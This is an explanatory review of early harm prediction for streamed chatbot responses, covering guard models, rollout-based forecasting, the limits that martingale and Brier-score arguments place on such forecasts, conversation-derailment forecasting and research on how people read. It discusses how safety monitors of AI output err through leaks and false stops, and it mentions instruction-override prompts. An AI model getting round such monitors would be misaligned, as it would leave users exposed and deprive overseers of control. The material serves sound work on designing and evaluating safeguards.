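# How reliably can the harmfulness of text be predicted before the text is finished?

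## What is being predicted, and why before the text ends?

In early harm prediction, a person or machine reads the opening of a text and estimates whether the finished text will count as harmful. This matters mostly because chatbots show their answers while they are still producing them, so anyone who wants to stop a harmful answer in time has to act on its beginning.

### One token at a time

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text in small pieces called tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the process in one line:

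$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, meaning the tokens produced so far, and $p$ assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model draws one token, appends it, and repeats the calculation with the longer text until generation stops at step $T$. The tokens that come after the prefix are the continuation. Because each draw usually involves chance, the same forty-token prefix can lead to many different continuations.

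Streaming means showing the response piece by piece as the model generates it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses*, the company's interface by default sends nothing until the whole output is ready. With streaming, an application can print the beginning while the model works on the rest, so users wait less. In NVIDIA's measurements of its own safety-checking service, reported in *Working with Streaming Output*, streaming cut the average time to the first token by 85%.

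Companies that run chatbots often use a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe under a policy, a written account of what counts as harm. For example, the policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) includes detailed instructions for violence, the unauthorised sharing of personal data and the encouragement of self-harm. Many guard models are designed to classify complete texts. A company using one can hold back the chatbot's answer until all of it has been checked, which makes the user wait, or stream the answer as it is generated, in which case the user may read the harmful part before the guard has classified it.

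Developers' manuals present the timing of safety checks as a choice. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default that finishes every check before showing any text, and warns that violating content may briefly appear under the faster setting. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* similarly warns that, under its fast setting, the user already has the tokens up to the point where a check blocks the content. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two outcomes, a leak followed by a withdrawal or a delay in service. Waiting also wastes computation when the answer is blocked, because the model has already written all of it.

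Yu and colleagues put a buffer between the model and the screen. The buffer collects tokens into sentences and releases each sentence only after the guard has passed it, so the user waits for one sentence instead of a whole answer. But the guard still has to pass or block each sentence without access to the next one.

Prompts labelled malicious often get harmless answers, so judging the prompt, which is complete before the answer starts, is not a reliable substitute for judging the answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put 6,000 prompts to seven language models. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious in their source datasets, but only 509 of the 6,000 (8.5%) drew a harmful response from at least one model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, since many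 of the labels marked attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for something harmful. Still, a company that refused every prompt with such a label would turn away many people who would have received harmless answers.

### Three questions about an unfinished text

So the guard has to assess an incomplete response. Discussions of streaming guards tend to conflate three questions about what it should estimate, and these can have different answers for the same prefix.

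One question is whether the prefix, the text written so far, is already unsafe on its own. Boundary detection means finding the first point at which it becomes unsafe.

Another question is whether this particular text will be judged unsafe when it is finished. The answer is its final judgment, the yes-or-no label that a stated judge gives the finished text under a stated policy, so it isn't available until the text is complete.

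Then there is the question of how often texts that begin this way would end unsafe. The answer is a proportion, and estimating it is forecasting. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, define it as an expected value:

$$V^{*}(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim q}\left[\,\mathcal{O}(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y})\,\right]$$

A judge $\mathcal{O}$ scores a completed text between 0 and 1, and the quantity being predicted is the average of that score over all the continuations $\tilde{y}$ that a source $q$ might supply for the prefix $y_{\le t}$. This average can't be computed exactly, so Kavumba and colleagues sample a handful of continuations, known as rollouts, and average their scores. If the judge gives 12 of 16 rollouts a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, the estimate is 0.75. The choice of $q$ matters a good deal, because a model that tends to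 break off and refuse will produce less harmful endings than one without safety training, and the same prefix will get a different score.

Kavumba and colleagues give the example of a text that opens "To build a bomb, first you must". Those words contain no useful information, so a boundary detector may reasonably call them safe, but a forecaster should give them a high score. Confusing the two tasks can also cause harmless text to be labelled unsafe. If a developer copies the final label of a harmful answer onto each of its prefixes, even "I" or "The" is labelled unsafe when the answer starts with it. The Qwen team, which built Qwen3Guard, met a related problem with rollouts, which can make a harmless token look dangerous only because the models that write the continuations readily produce harmful text. The team therefore added a judge instructed to assess only the prefix and not to guess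 what comes next.

A well-calibrated forecast, where about 30% of the texts scored 0.3 end up harmful, is also the best anyone can offer on how a particular text will end. The forecast still describes many texts, so a single text can turn out otherwise without showing that the forecast is wrong.

### A cleaning tip, cut off four times

Suppose a user asks how to whiten the grout between bathroom tiles, and the chatbot answers:

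*To get grout white again, mix bleach with vinegar and scrub it in. That is the advice in a video that thousands of people have passed on. Do not follow it: the two together give off chlorine gas. Use one cleaner at a time and rinse well in between.*

The finished text is safe and useful. The table shows it cut off at four points. The numbers in the last column are invented, but their order should be about right.

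| The text breaks off after | Is the prefix already unsafe? | Will this text end unsafe? | Of 100 texts that begin this way, how many end unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mix bleach" | No | No | 5 |
| "scrub it in." | Yes | No | 80 |
| "have passed on." | Open to dispute | No | 40 |
| "chlorine gas." | No | No | 1 |

After "mix bleach", the text is unlikely to turn out harmful, because most people who write those words continue "with water". Once the tip is complete, the prefix gives dangerous advice in earnest, and most texts that do so never retract it. The sentence about the video changes the prediction, because the chatbot now appears to be reporting the tip rather than giving it. Some writers who report a tip like this go on to debunk it and others say that it works, which is why the figure is 40. Whether the prefix is unsafe at that point depends on how strictly one reads the policy,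 since it contains the dangerous advice but not yet the warning. After the warning, there is almost no chance that the text will end up harmful, though it could still add other bad advice.

The answer about this text's own ending is "No" in every row because it depends on the whole text, not on any prefix. Nobody could have known it after "scrub it in". A forecaster who gave an 80% chance of harm at that point made no mistake; this text was one of the 20 in 100 that would turn out safe. A guard that halted the answer there would still have made a false stop, which means halting a text that would have been judged safe if finished. In a streaming system, it would also have left the user with the tip but not the warning, unless the system withdrew the text already shown.

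Real guards make this kind of mistake. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that blocks the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word, although the passage is about preventing overdoses.

### Harm that later words can undo, and harm that they cannot

The warning makes the cleaning tip safe because later text can prevent that kind of harm. If the chatbot had instead given out a private person's home address and then asked readers not to go there, the request would not have helped, because readers would already have the address. This is lasting harm, which no later text can undo. Working instructions for a weapon also cause lasting harm, even if the next paragraph strongly condemns their use.

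The cleaning tip is an example of context-dependent harm, which depends on the stance or frame of the whole text. Later words can remove or add such harm. For example, a correct list of products never to mix becomes harmful if the last line recommends one of the mixtures as a prank on a flatmate.

A late reversal is later text that changes the harm judgment the prefix alone would have received. This is the central difficulty for context-dependent harm, because even when a prefix is correctly judged unsafe, the finished text could be judged either way. Late reversals hardly matter for lasting harm. Once the prefix contains the address, the finished text will be unsafe whatever follows, so a guard that classifies the prefix correctly can stop there with no risk of a false stop. With this kind of harm, the judgment can change only from safe to unsafe, when an innocent opening leads up to an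 address, and a boundary detector will detect that change when it happens.

It may detect the harm too late if the address is already on the screen. Forecasting gives more time to intervene when the harm is lasting, and when the harm depends on context, it can help avoid stopping texts that look harmful halfway through but turn out not to be. The distinction between the two kinds of harm is also less clear in a streaming system than in theory, because a user who closes the window after "scrub it in" never sees the warning that follows.

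### Counting a guard's mistakes

Research on guards often uses three measures of accuracy. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if recall and precision are both high.

The counts below are calculated from the rates Mishra and colleagues report for the best of their five classifiers, which took the prompt and the full response as input.

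| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 218 | 31 | 249 |
| Safe | 73 | 6,676 | 6,749 |

Recall is 218 out of 249, or 88%. The false positive rate is 73 out of 6,749, or about 1%. Precision is 218 out of 291, or 75%, and F1 is 0.81. Harmful texts are rare in this collection, as they are likely to be in ordinary use, which makes accuracy and the false positive rate misleading. A guard that never flagged anything would classify about 96% of these texts correctly but have a recall of zero. With a false positive rate of about 1%, one flag in four still falls on a safe text.

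When Mishra and colleagues gave the same classifier only the prompt, recall fell only slightly, to 85%, but false alarms rose from 73 to roughly 2,800 and F1 dropped to 0.13. The test was harsh because the classifier had been trained on prompts and responses together, but it shows why recall should never be reported alone.

A streaming guard checks the same text many times, and any one of those checks can cut it off. Yu and colleagues therefore use a streaming false positive rate, which counts a safe text as an error if the guard flags it at any prefix. The cleaning tip would count as an error even if the guard classified it as safe a sentence later. If each of twenty checks had an independent 1% chance of error, about 18% of safe texts would be flagged at least once. Errors on successive prefixes of one text tend to coincide, so the real figure should be lower, but it will still exceed 1%.

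### Whose final judgment?

The final label depends on a policy and on a judge who can err, but all of these counts are made as if it were the truth.

Policies differ on what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The Qwen team tested the same classifier on two public collections of prompts, counting controversial cases first as unsafe (the strict reading) and then as safe (the lenient one). On Aegis, F1 was 91 out of 100 with the strict reading and 76 with the lenient one. On OpenAI's moderation set, it was 69 with the strict reading and 81 with the lenient one. Which reading scored higher depended on where each collection's makers had drawn the line between safe and unsafe.

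Judges who share a policy also disagree. Two people labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs for Mishra and colleagues and gave the same label to 92.6% of them. But one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103, so they agreed on only 93 harmful pairs. If either person's labels were treated as correct, the other's would score an F1 of about 0.70. The classifier in the table above scored higher, though on a different sample. It was also tested against the labels of an automated judge of the kind it had learned from, so part of its score may reflect having learned that judge's labelling patterns.

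Automated judges supply many of the labels. Li and colleagues, for example, labelled their newly generated responses by majority vote of three moderation services. Such judges are not obviously more consistent than people. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three of them flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same answers on average, and they agreed only moderately on which ones. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that every pair of language models used as annotators disagreed on 10 to 20% of samples. When people relabelled prompts from a widely used collection for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they confirmed only 72.5% of the original labels and made corrections in both directions.

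Some of the mismatch between early and final judgments would therefore remain even if the guard could read every text to the end. Isolating the effect of the missing ending would require having the same judge label both the prefix and the finished text, and checking how often that judge gives the same finished text different labels when labeling it twice.

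## How much can an unfinished text reveal about its ending?

Even if a judge always gave the same finished text the same label, a forecaster would still face some uncertainty, because one opening can lead to many endings. Probability theory limits how much of that uncertainty a forecaster can remove and how often a good forecaster will raise a false alarm.

### The ideal forecast

Let $H$ be 1 if the final judgment on a text is "harmful" and 0 if it is "safe". The ideal forecast after $t$ tokens is the probability

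$$V(t) = P(H = 1 \mid \text{prefix up to } t)$$

For a judge who answers only yes or no, this is the same as Kavumba and colleagues' expected score. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a chatbot's response in the same way. Before the first token, $V(0)$ is the base rate, the share of all such texts that end up harmful. At the last token the text is complete, so $V$ is 0 or 1 if the judge is consistent. $V$ is the forecast of someone who knows how often each prefix leads to each kind of ending, and no real classifier computes it exactly.

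As words arrive, $V$ moves up and down, but its expected next value always equals its present value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(t+1) \mid \text{prefix up to } t\right] = V(t)$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property holds because, if 80 of 100 texts with the same prefix end up harmful, grouping the 100 by their next word doesn't change the total of 80.

The forecast for the grout-cleaning tip, cut off after "scrub it in", was 0.8. Suppose one writer in five goes on to attribute the tip to somebody else, which lowers the forecast to 0.4. The forecasts must still average 0.8, so the forecast for the other four must rise to 0.9 (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.8).

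A forecast that drifts predictably is miscalibrated. If a guard's scores of 0.6 fell to 0.5 on average by the next sentence, a score of 0.5 from the start would have been more accurate. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, test for such drift in predictions of basketball games by plotting later forecasts against earlier ones and checking whether the points cluster around the diagonal. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, proved that a series of forecasts of one event is calibrated, given all the forecasts so far, exactly when it has no predictable drift (that is, it is a martingale) and its last forecast is calibrated.

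### The error that no classifier can remove

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose 100 texts share the same prefix and 30 of them turn out to be harmful. A forecaster who has only the prefix has to give all 100 the same forecast.

| Forecast for all 100 texts | Squared error on each of the 30 harmful texts | Squared error on each of the 70 safe texts | Brier score |
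|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

The best forecast is 0.3, and it still scores 0.21. More generally, a forecast $p$ for a prefix with ideal forecast $V$ has an expected score of

$$V(1-p)^2 + (1-V)p^2 = (p-V)^2 + V(1-V)$$

A better classifier can reduce $(p-V)^2$ to zero, but it can't reduce $V(1-V)$. No classifier that reads only the prefix, however large, can have an average squared error below the average of $V(1-V)$ over all prefixes. For a single prefix, $V(1-V)$ is highest, at 0.25, when harmful and safe endings are equally likely. A classifier that must answer "harmful" or "safe" faces a similar limit. With these 100 texts, the best it can do is answer "safe" every time and be wrong about 30 of them.

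This floor applies only when researchers compare forecasts with actual outcomes. Huang and colleagues instead compare their classifier's forecasts with the share of 16 sampled continuations that end harmfully. After ten tokens, the classifier's Brier score was 0.014 on one combination of chatbot and prompts. This is good evidence that it estimates $V$ well in that setting, but the score isn't comparable with the 0.21 above. By their measure, a forecast of 0.3 for each of the 100 texts would score close to zero, even though nobody could tell which 30 would end harmfully.

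### Why the floor falls as the text grows

After "scrub it in", the floor for the cleaning tip is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. One sentence later it is 0.24 for the one text in five that attributes the tip to somebody else and 0.09 for the others, which averages 0.12. The difference of 0.04 is exactly the average squared change in the forecast. This holds in general:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(t+1)\bigl(1-V(t+1)\bigr)\right] = V(t)\bigl(1-V(t)\bigr) - \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(V(t+1)-V(t)\bigr)^2\right]$$

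where both averages are over the possible next tokens after the same prefix. A square can't be negative, so the floor never rises on average. It can rise for a particular text, as it does here when the attribution makes the ending harder to guess.

How quickly the floor falls depends on where the informative words are. A token that leaves the forecast unchanged doesn't lower the floor. If the text's harmfulness depends on the last sentence, most of the uncertainty remains until that sentence is read.

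Foster and Stine show that the squared changes in an ideal forecast over a whole sequence add up to $\pi(1-\pi)$ on average, where $\pi$ is the initial forecast. If 2% of texts end up harmful, the average sum is about 0.02. This gives a second test of a guard. If its score moves between 0.2 and 0.6 ten times during an answer, the squared changes add up to 1.6, about 80 times the average for an ideal forecast. A guard that did this routinely would be reacting to noise.

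### How often a good forecaster raises an alarm

A streaming guard stops a text the first time its score reaches a threshold. For an ideal forecaster, the limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the number of checks, even though more checks seem to mean more false alarms.

Suppose that 2% of texts end harmful and that the threshold is 0.5. Freeze the forecast for each text at the moment of the alarm, and let the forecasts for the other texts run to the end. By the martingale property, the average of these final numbers over all texts is still 0.02. Every flagged text contributes at least 0.5 to that average and every other text at least 0, so

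$$0.02 \ge 0.5 \times P(\text{alarm}), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad P(\text{alarm}) \le 0.04$$

This is a case of Ville's inequality, by which the chance of $V$ ever reaching a threshold $c$ is at most $V(0)/c$. Each text had at least an even chance of ending harmful when it was flagged, so at least half of the flagged texts do. Out of 10,000 texts, the forecaster flags at most 400, of which at most 200 are false alarms. With a threshold of 0.9, it flags at most 222, of which at most about 22 are false alarms.

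The guarantee fails if the scores are miscalibrated. Suppose the guard raises an alarm at a score of 0.5, but only one in ten texts with that score ends up harmful. The guard could then flag up to 20% of all texts, and nine in ten alarms would be false. Scores can become this inflated when developers calibrate a guard on a test set in which half the texts are harmful. If only 2% of texts are harmful in actual use, and harmful and safe texts otherwise look the same as in the test set, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a risk of only 2%.

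Calibrating each check separately isn't enough either. A guard might make 20 checks, each time giving a score of 0.5 to 2% of the texts, half of which end harmful, and a score of about 0.01 to the rest. Every check is well calibrated on its own. But if each check picks out a different group of safe texts, the guard will eventually flag 20% of all texts by mistake, five times the total that Ville's inequality allows. This happens because the guard ignores its earlier scores when it gives a new one. Wilkinson and Ferro's definition rules this out by requiring every forecast to take account of those before it.

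Random spikes have a similar effect. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, note that one anomalous score at the second comment is enough to flag a conversation that stays civil. They therefore also evaluate models by their average score over the conversation, which is less sensitive to spikes. But a guard that has to stop a text midway can't use this average, because it includes scores that come later.

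### The same words from different writers

$V$ depends on both the prefix and its writer. Suppose a careless chatbot and a cautious one both write the cleaning tip up to "scrub it in". The careless one rarely corrects the mistake, and 80% of its texts end up harmful. The cautious one usually adds a warning, so only 10% of its texts do. If the writer is a person, the figure could be even lower for a safety trainer who opens with a bad example, or higher for a prankster.

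A forecaster who doesn't know which chatbot is writing, and thinks both equally likely, should give 0.45. The lowest Brier score the forecaster can expect is then about 0.25. If the forecaster knows the writer, the lowest expected score is 0.16 for the careless chatbot and 0.09 for the cautious one, or 0.125 on average. Knowing the writer therefore removes about half of the unavoidable error in this example. A guard calibrated on one chatbot can also be badly wrong about another. If a company used the careless chatbot's score of 0.8 to stop the cautious one at this point, nine in ten stops would be false alarms.

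How often a guard catches harm early depends partly on which language model wrote the continuations it was trained on. Kavumba and colleagues trained versions of the same guard on continuations from different models and tested them on the same harmful answers. The version trained on continuations from a Llama model flagged 93.8% of the answers by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, compared with 85.9% for the version trained on continuations from a Qwen model.

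Developers can use rollouts to estimate $V$ for a chatbot. A person writes each text only once, so estimates for human writers have to come from many texts with similar openings.

### Forecasting when people write the ending

Researchers have studied this question most closely in online conversations, where they try to predict whether a civil discussion will turn into personal attacks. This differs somewhat from predicting how one author's text will end, because the outcome also depends on how other people reply.

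In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) collected 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors. They paired each discussion that ended in an attack with one from the same talk page that stayed civil, so that a forecaster couldn't succeed just by recognising heated topics. The forecaster saw only the first comment and first reply of each discussion in a pair, and had to pick the one that would derail. Discussions that opened with direct questions, or with sentences starting with "you", derailed more often. Greetings, thanks and hedges such as "I think" were more common in those that stayed civil. Forecasts based on these cues were still 67.4% accurate when the attack came after the fourth comment, so the cues help predict more than the next reply.

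A moderator doesn't know whether or when an attack will come. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, therefore built a model that makes a new forecast after every comment and raises an alarm once any forecast passes a threshold. When it correctly predicted an attack, its first alarm came an average of three comments ahead on Wikipedia and four on Reddit. But it also raised an alarm in 44% of the civil Wikipedia discussions and 51% of the civil Reddit ones.

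*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) later compared 13 models under the same rules, using a larger Reddit collection of 19,578 conversations. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) was the first to test people on the comment-by-comment task. Nine volunteers revealed conversations one comment at a time and decided after each comment whether to raise an alarm. In all of these tests, half the conversations derailed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

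| Forecaster | What the forecaster reads | Accuracy on Wikipedia | Accuracy on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, politeness and opening cues | First comment and reply | 61.6% | |
| Zhang and colleagues, the same cues plus toxicity scores | First comment and reply | 64.9% | |
| Zhang and colleagues, majority of three volunteers | First comment and reply | 72% | |
| Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil | Each comment in turn | 66.5% | 63.4% |
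| Tran and colleagues, best model | Each comment in turn | 69.2% | 71.0% |
| Kim and colleagues, volunteers in their second round | Each comment in turn | | about 70% |

Accuracy has improved slowly, and people do about as well as the best models, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about the ending. This isn't proof, because the best model, Gemma2 9B, is a small open model from 2024, and Tran and colleagues tested none with more than 14 billion parameters. A stronger model might find cues that these models and the volunteers miss.

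Some of the error probably comes from training. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, note that models usually learn to predict whether the next comment is an attack, but then have to predict whether any later comment will be one. Tran and colleagues suspect this makes models overestimate the risk in tense moments that pass. The best alarm thresholds for their top six models averaged 0.65, and 28 of 30 were above 0.5. That fits their explanation, although a well-calibrated forecaster might also do better with a higher threshold because waiting brings more information.

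In their second round, the volunteers wrongly flagged 15.6% of the civil conversations, against 36.2% for the model on the same sample, but they caught only 55.6% of the attacks. Kim and colleagues also found that the model's risk score fell after 61% of its alarms, compared with 24% of the volunteers' alarms. The model's 61% could still fit a calibrated forecast, which shouldn't drift predictably but can fall more often than it rises if the rises are larger. The count also leaves out cases in which the very next comment was the attack, which is when the score should have risen most.

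To imitate the volunteers' patience, Kim and colleagues had a language model write ten possible next replies at each tense moment. Their system held back the alarm if at least eight of the replies brought the risk score below the threshold. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% of civil conversations, and the share of attacks caught fell from 76.1% to 68.4%, which left accuracy at 70.9%. Averaging the risk scores after the ten replies didn't help. This is expected from the martingale property, because the average of the possible next forecasts is the present forecast. Simulated people are also imperfect substitutes for real ones. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025), which also predicts derailment from generated replies, lists writing a turn for the wrong speaker as a common failure.

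Performance would look much worse at a realistic base rate, a limitation of balanced test sets that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge. Suppose 2% of conversations derailed, or 200 in every 10,000. Kim and colleagues' model without the delay would correctly flag about 152 of those 200, but it would also flag about 3,400 civil conversations. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, compared with at least half for an ideal forecaster with a threshold of 0.5. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

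### When judges disagree about the finished text

So far we have assumed that the complete text determines the final judgment. If annotators disagree, $V$ may not reach 0 or 1 even at the last token. Suppose two-thirds of annotators would call a finished text harmful, and the label comes from one annotator chosen at random. The best forecast given the whole text is then 0.67, and its expected Brier score is 0.22.

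Disagreement also lowers the measured accuracy of early forecasts. Suppose a forecaster predicts the consensus judgment correctly 80% of the time, but 10% of the test labels depart from that consensus at random. The forecast and the label will both match the consensus on 72% of texts and both depart from it on another 2%, so measured accuracy will be 74%. Even a perfect forecaster would score only 90%.

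Gaps of this kind also occur in real test sets of finished text. Huang and colleagues had three strong language models judge whether complete responses were harmful, and the models' judgments matched the test set's labels only 74% to 80% of the time. The models recognised at least 96% of the responses labelled harmful but also flagged 39% to 49% of those labelled safe. Huang and colleagues also trained a much smaller judge for the task, which matched 94% of the labels. The strong models probably applied a stricter standard than the annotators did, rather than misunderstanding the responses.

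Not seeing the ending may account for only a small part of a streaming guard's measured error. Kavumba and colleagues compared guards on six public test sets. The best guard that waited for the full response had an average F1 of 83.6 out of 100, and their own streaming guard reached 81.9.

Researchers can avoid some of this noise by discarding disputed texts, but that makes the test easier. When Zhang and colleagues asked annotators whether finished conversations ended in a personal attack, agreement was only 67.8%. They kept the 14% of candidate conversations that all three annotators said ended in an attack. The Wikipedia accuracies above therefore come from conversations with unusually clear endings, and forecasters would probably match the labels less often on the ones left out.

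## How do human readers judge a sentence as it unfolds, and how do they revise?

Early forecasts have to match labels that come from people or from models trained on people's labels. These people form opinions of a text as they read it. They interpret each word as it arrives and revise the interpretation when later words contradict it, a process psycholinguists call incremental comprehension. Experiments on single sentences show how much readers understand before a sentence ends and how fully they abandon a wrong first interpretation.

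### Measuring comprehension in mid-sentence

People can't report their interpretation of a sentence several times a second, so researchers use indirect measures such as eye movements and reading times. People who hear a sentence while looking at a picture tend to look at whatever the sentence is about, often within a few hundred milliseconds. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word and hides the previous one. A long gap between presses suggests that a word caused difficulty, though the delay often appears a word or two later.

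Electrodes on the scalp can also pick up the brain's electrical response to a word. About 250 milliseconds after a word appears, the voltage starts to dip, reaching its lowest point at around 400 milliseconds. Researchers call this dip the N400. Every word produces one, and it is larger when the word is hard to relate to its context, as with the last word of Kutas and Hillyard's example, "He took his coffee with cream and dog". The differences in size are a few millionths of a volt at most, so researchers have to average the signal over many words and usually many people.

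*Incremental interpretation at verbs* (Altmann and Kamide, 1999) used eye movements to test whether listeners anticipate the object of a verb. Twenty-four students saw pictures such as a boy sitting among a cake, a toy train, a toy car and a balloon, and heard either "the boy will eat the cake" or "the boy will move the cake". The cake was the only edible thing pictured, so "eat" identified the object but "move" did not. The students first looked at the cake before hearing its name on 54% of trials with "eat" and 38% with "move". On average, their eyes began moving to the cake 85 milliseconds before the start of the noun with "eat" and 127 milliseconds after it with "move".

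These students had to decide whether each sentence could apply to the picture, which may have encouraged them to guess ahead. In a second experiment, another 24 students only looked and listened. The cake was the only edible object in view, yet they looked at it early on just 32% of trials after "eat", compared with 18% after "move". The average first look now came after the noun had begun for both verbs. So the verb changes what listeners expect, but only modestly.

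### How specific are readers' predictions?

Without a picture, readers face far more possible continuations. Researchers estimate what readers expect with cloze probability, the share of people who continue a sentence fragment with a given word. This works much like the rollouts described earlier, except that people write the continuations. After "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", 86% of people continue with "a", and when "a" is added to the fragment, 89% continue with "kite".

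DeLong, Urbach and Kutas used this sentence in an influential 2005 experiment. English has "a" before consonant sounds and "an" before vowel sounds, so a reader who expects "kite" should find "an" surprising, even though the two articles mean the same thing. DeLong and colleagues reported that the N400 to the article shrank steadily as the article's cloze probability rose. Many researchers took this as proof that people predict coming words in detail, down to the first sound, and predict more probable words more strongly.

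Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 participants, more than ten times the original number. They replicated the result for nouns, finding that a noun everyone expected produced an N400 about 2.2 microvolts smaller than one nobody expected. For articles, the estimated difference was only 0.3 microvolts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.67. In a separate test, the participants' brains responded clearly to errors such as "an kite", which shows that they were sensitive to the a/an rule. Nieuwland and colleagues concluded that the article effect may exist but is probably much smaller than DeLong and colleagues had reported.

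The dispute is still open. DeLong and colleagues pointed out that their experiment had included filler sentences and the replication had not, and other researchers found a small but significant article effect when they reanalysed the new data on a logarithmic scale. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, a review of this literature, lists such differences in method and analysis as possible limits on the replication's reliability. But there is also good reason to expect a small effect, since a well-calibrated reader would hardly change their forecast at "an". The article doesn't rule out a kite, because the boy may be flying an old kite, and in large collections of English text only about a third of such articles come directly before a noun.

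The noun result is less controversial, but it is weaker evidence of prediction because the effect appears only once readers reach the noun. They may have predicted the word or just found it easy to fit into the sentence. Whether readers evaluate a sentence's content before they reach the end matters more for judging harm, which rarely depends on the first sound of the next word.

### A moral reaction before the full stop

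Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues tested this directly in *Right or Wrong?* (2009) by recording the brain responses of 43 Dutch men as they filled in an attitude survey. Twenty-one belonged to a strict Christian party, which admitted only men at the time, and 22 were non-religious voters for parties with opposite views on moral questions. The survey included 90 statements on matters such as abortion, divorce and soft drugs, chosen after a web survey of 300 other men confirmed that the two groups disagreed about them.

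Each statement appeared one word at a time and contained a word that revealed its stance. For example, some men read "I think euthanasia is an acceptable course of action", and others read the same statement with "unacceptable". Van Berkum and colleagues found three differences between the responses to words that clashed with the reader's values and the responses to words that agreed with them.

| Time after the word appeared | Response to a clashing word | Likely meaning |
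|---|---|---|
| 200–250 milliseconds | More positive by 0.50 microvolts | Uncertain, perhaps the start of the late response below |
| 375–425 milliseconds | More negative by 0.50 microvolts (a larger N400) | Brief difficulty in making sense of the statement |
| 500–650 milliseconds | More positive by 0.46 microvolts | Extra attention to something unpleasant |

Both groups responded the same way, but to opposite words, so the response depended on the reader's values and not on the word. It also depended on the reader already knowing which issue the word referred to. In 90 control statements, the same evaluative words came before the issue, as in "I think it is acceptable" followed by the practice in question, and the responses to them didn't differ.

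The critical word stayed on the screen for about 550 milliseconds on average, followed by a 150-millisecond blank. All three responses therefore usually occurred before the next word appeared, so the reader of the euthanasia statement had reacted to it before seeing "course of action".

This is good evidence that people evaluate a prefix as they read it. It is much weaker evidence of how well that early evaluation predicts their final judgment. The main analysis included only statements that the reader went on to agree or disagree with strongly, in line with the rest of the group, which excluded about a third of the answers. When the researchers added the moderate answers back in, the three effects shrank by roughly a third. Nothing after the critical word changed a statement's stance, so the study did not test late reversals. The men also knew they would have to give an opinion, and people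 who read for another purpose may react less.

Later experiments support the general finding more clearly than the details. In *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that moral violations in short texts produced a positive brain response at the back of the head earlier than violations of meaning did, which suggests that readers process the two at least partly differently. However, *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, a feasibility study, did not find a larger late positive response to morally incongruent words than to congruent ones.

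### A garden path, step by step

An early evaluation is useful only if the reader can drop it when it turns out to be wrong. Psycholinguists study this kind of revision with garden-path sentences, whose openings lead readers to an interpretation that the rest of the sentence rules out. A famous example is "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed".

| Words read so far | What most readers understand | What the grammar allows |
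|---|---|---|
| "While Anna dressed" | Anna is dressing herself or someone else | Either |
| "the baby" | Anna is dressing the baby | Anna is dressing the baby, or a new clause about the baby has begun |
| "spit up" | Something has gone wrong, because nobody is doing the spitting | Only that Anna is dressing herself and the baby spits up |
| "on the bed" | The baby spat up on the bed, and perhaps Anna was dressing the baby | No change |

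Ceháková and Chromý (2023), in *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, use a theory by Fodor and Inoue to describe how readers repair a nearly identical sentence. The reader first attaches the unexpected verb, "spit up", even though the result is ungrammatical. The verb needs a subject, so the reader takes "the baby" from "dressed". That leaves "dressed" without an object, and the reader has to reinterpret it as "dressed herself". Readers can't avoid finding a subject for "spit up", because the sentence makes no sense without one. But they can easily skip reinterpreting "dressed", because nothing later in the sentence depends on it.

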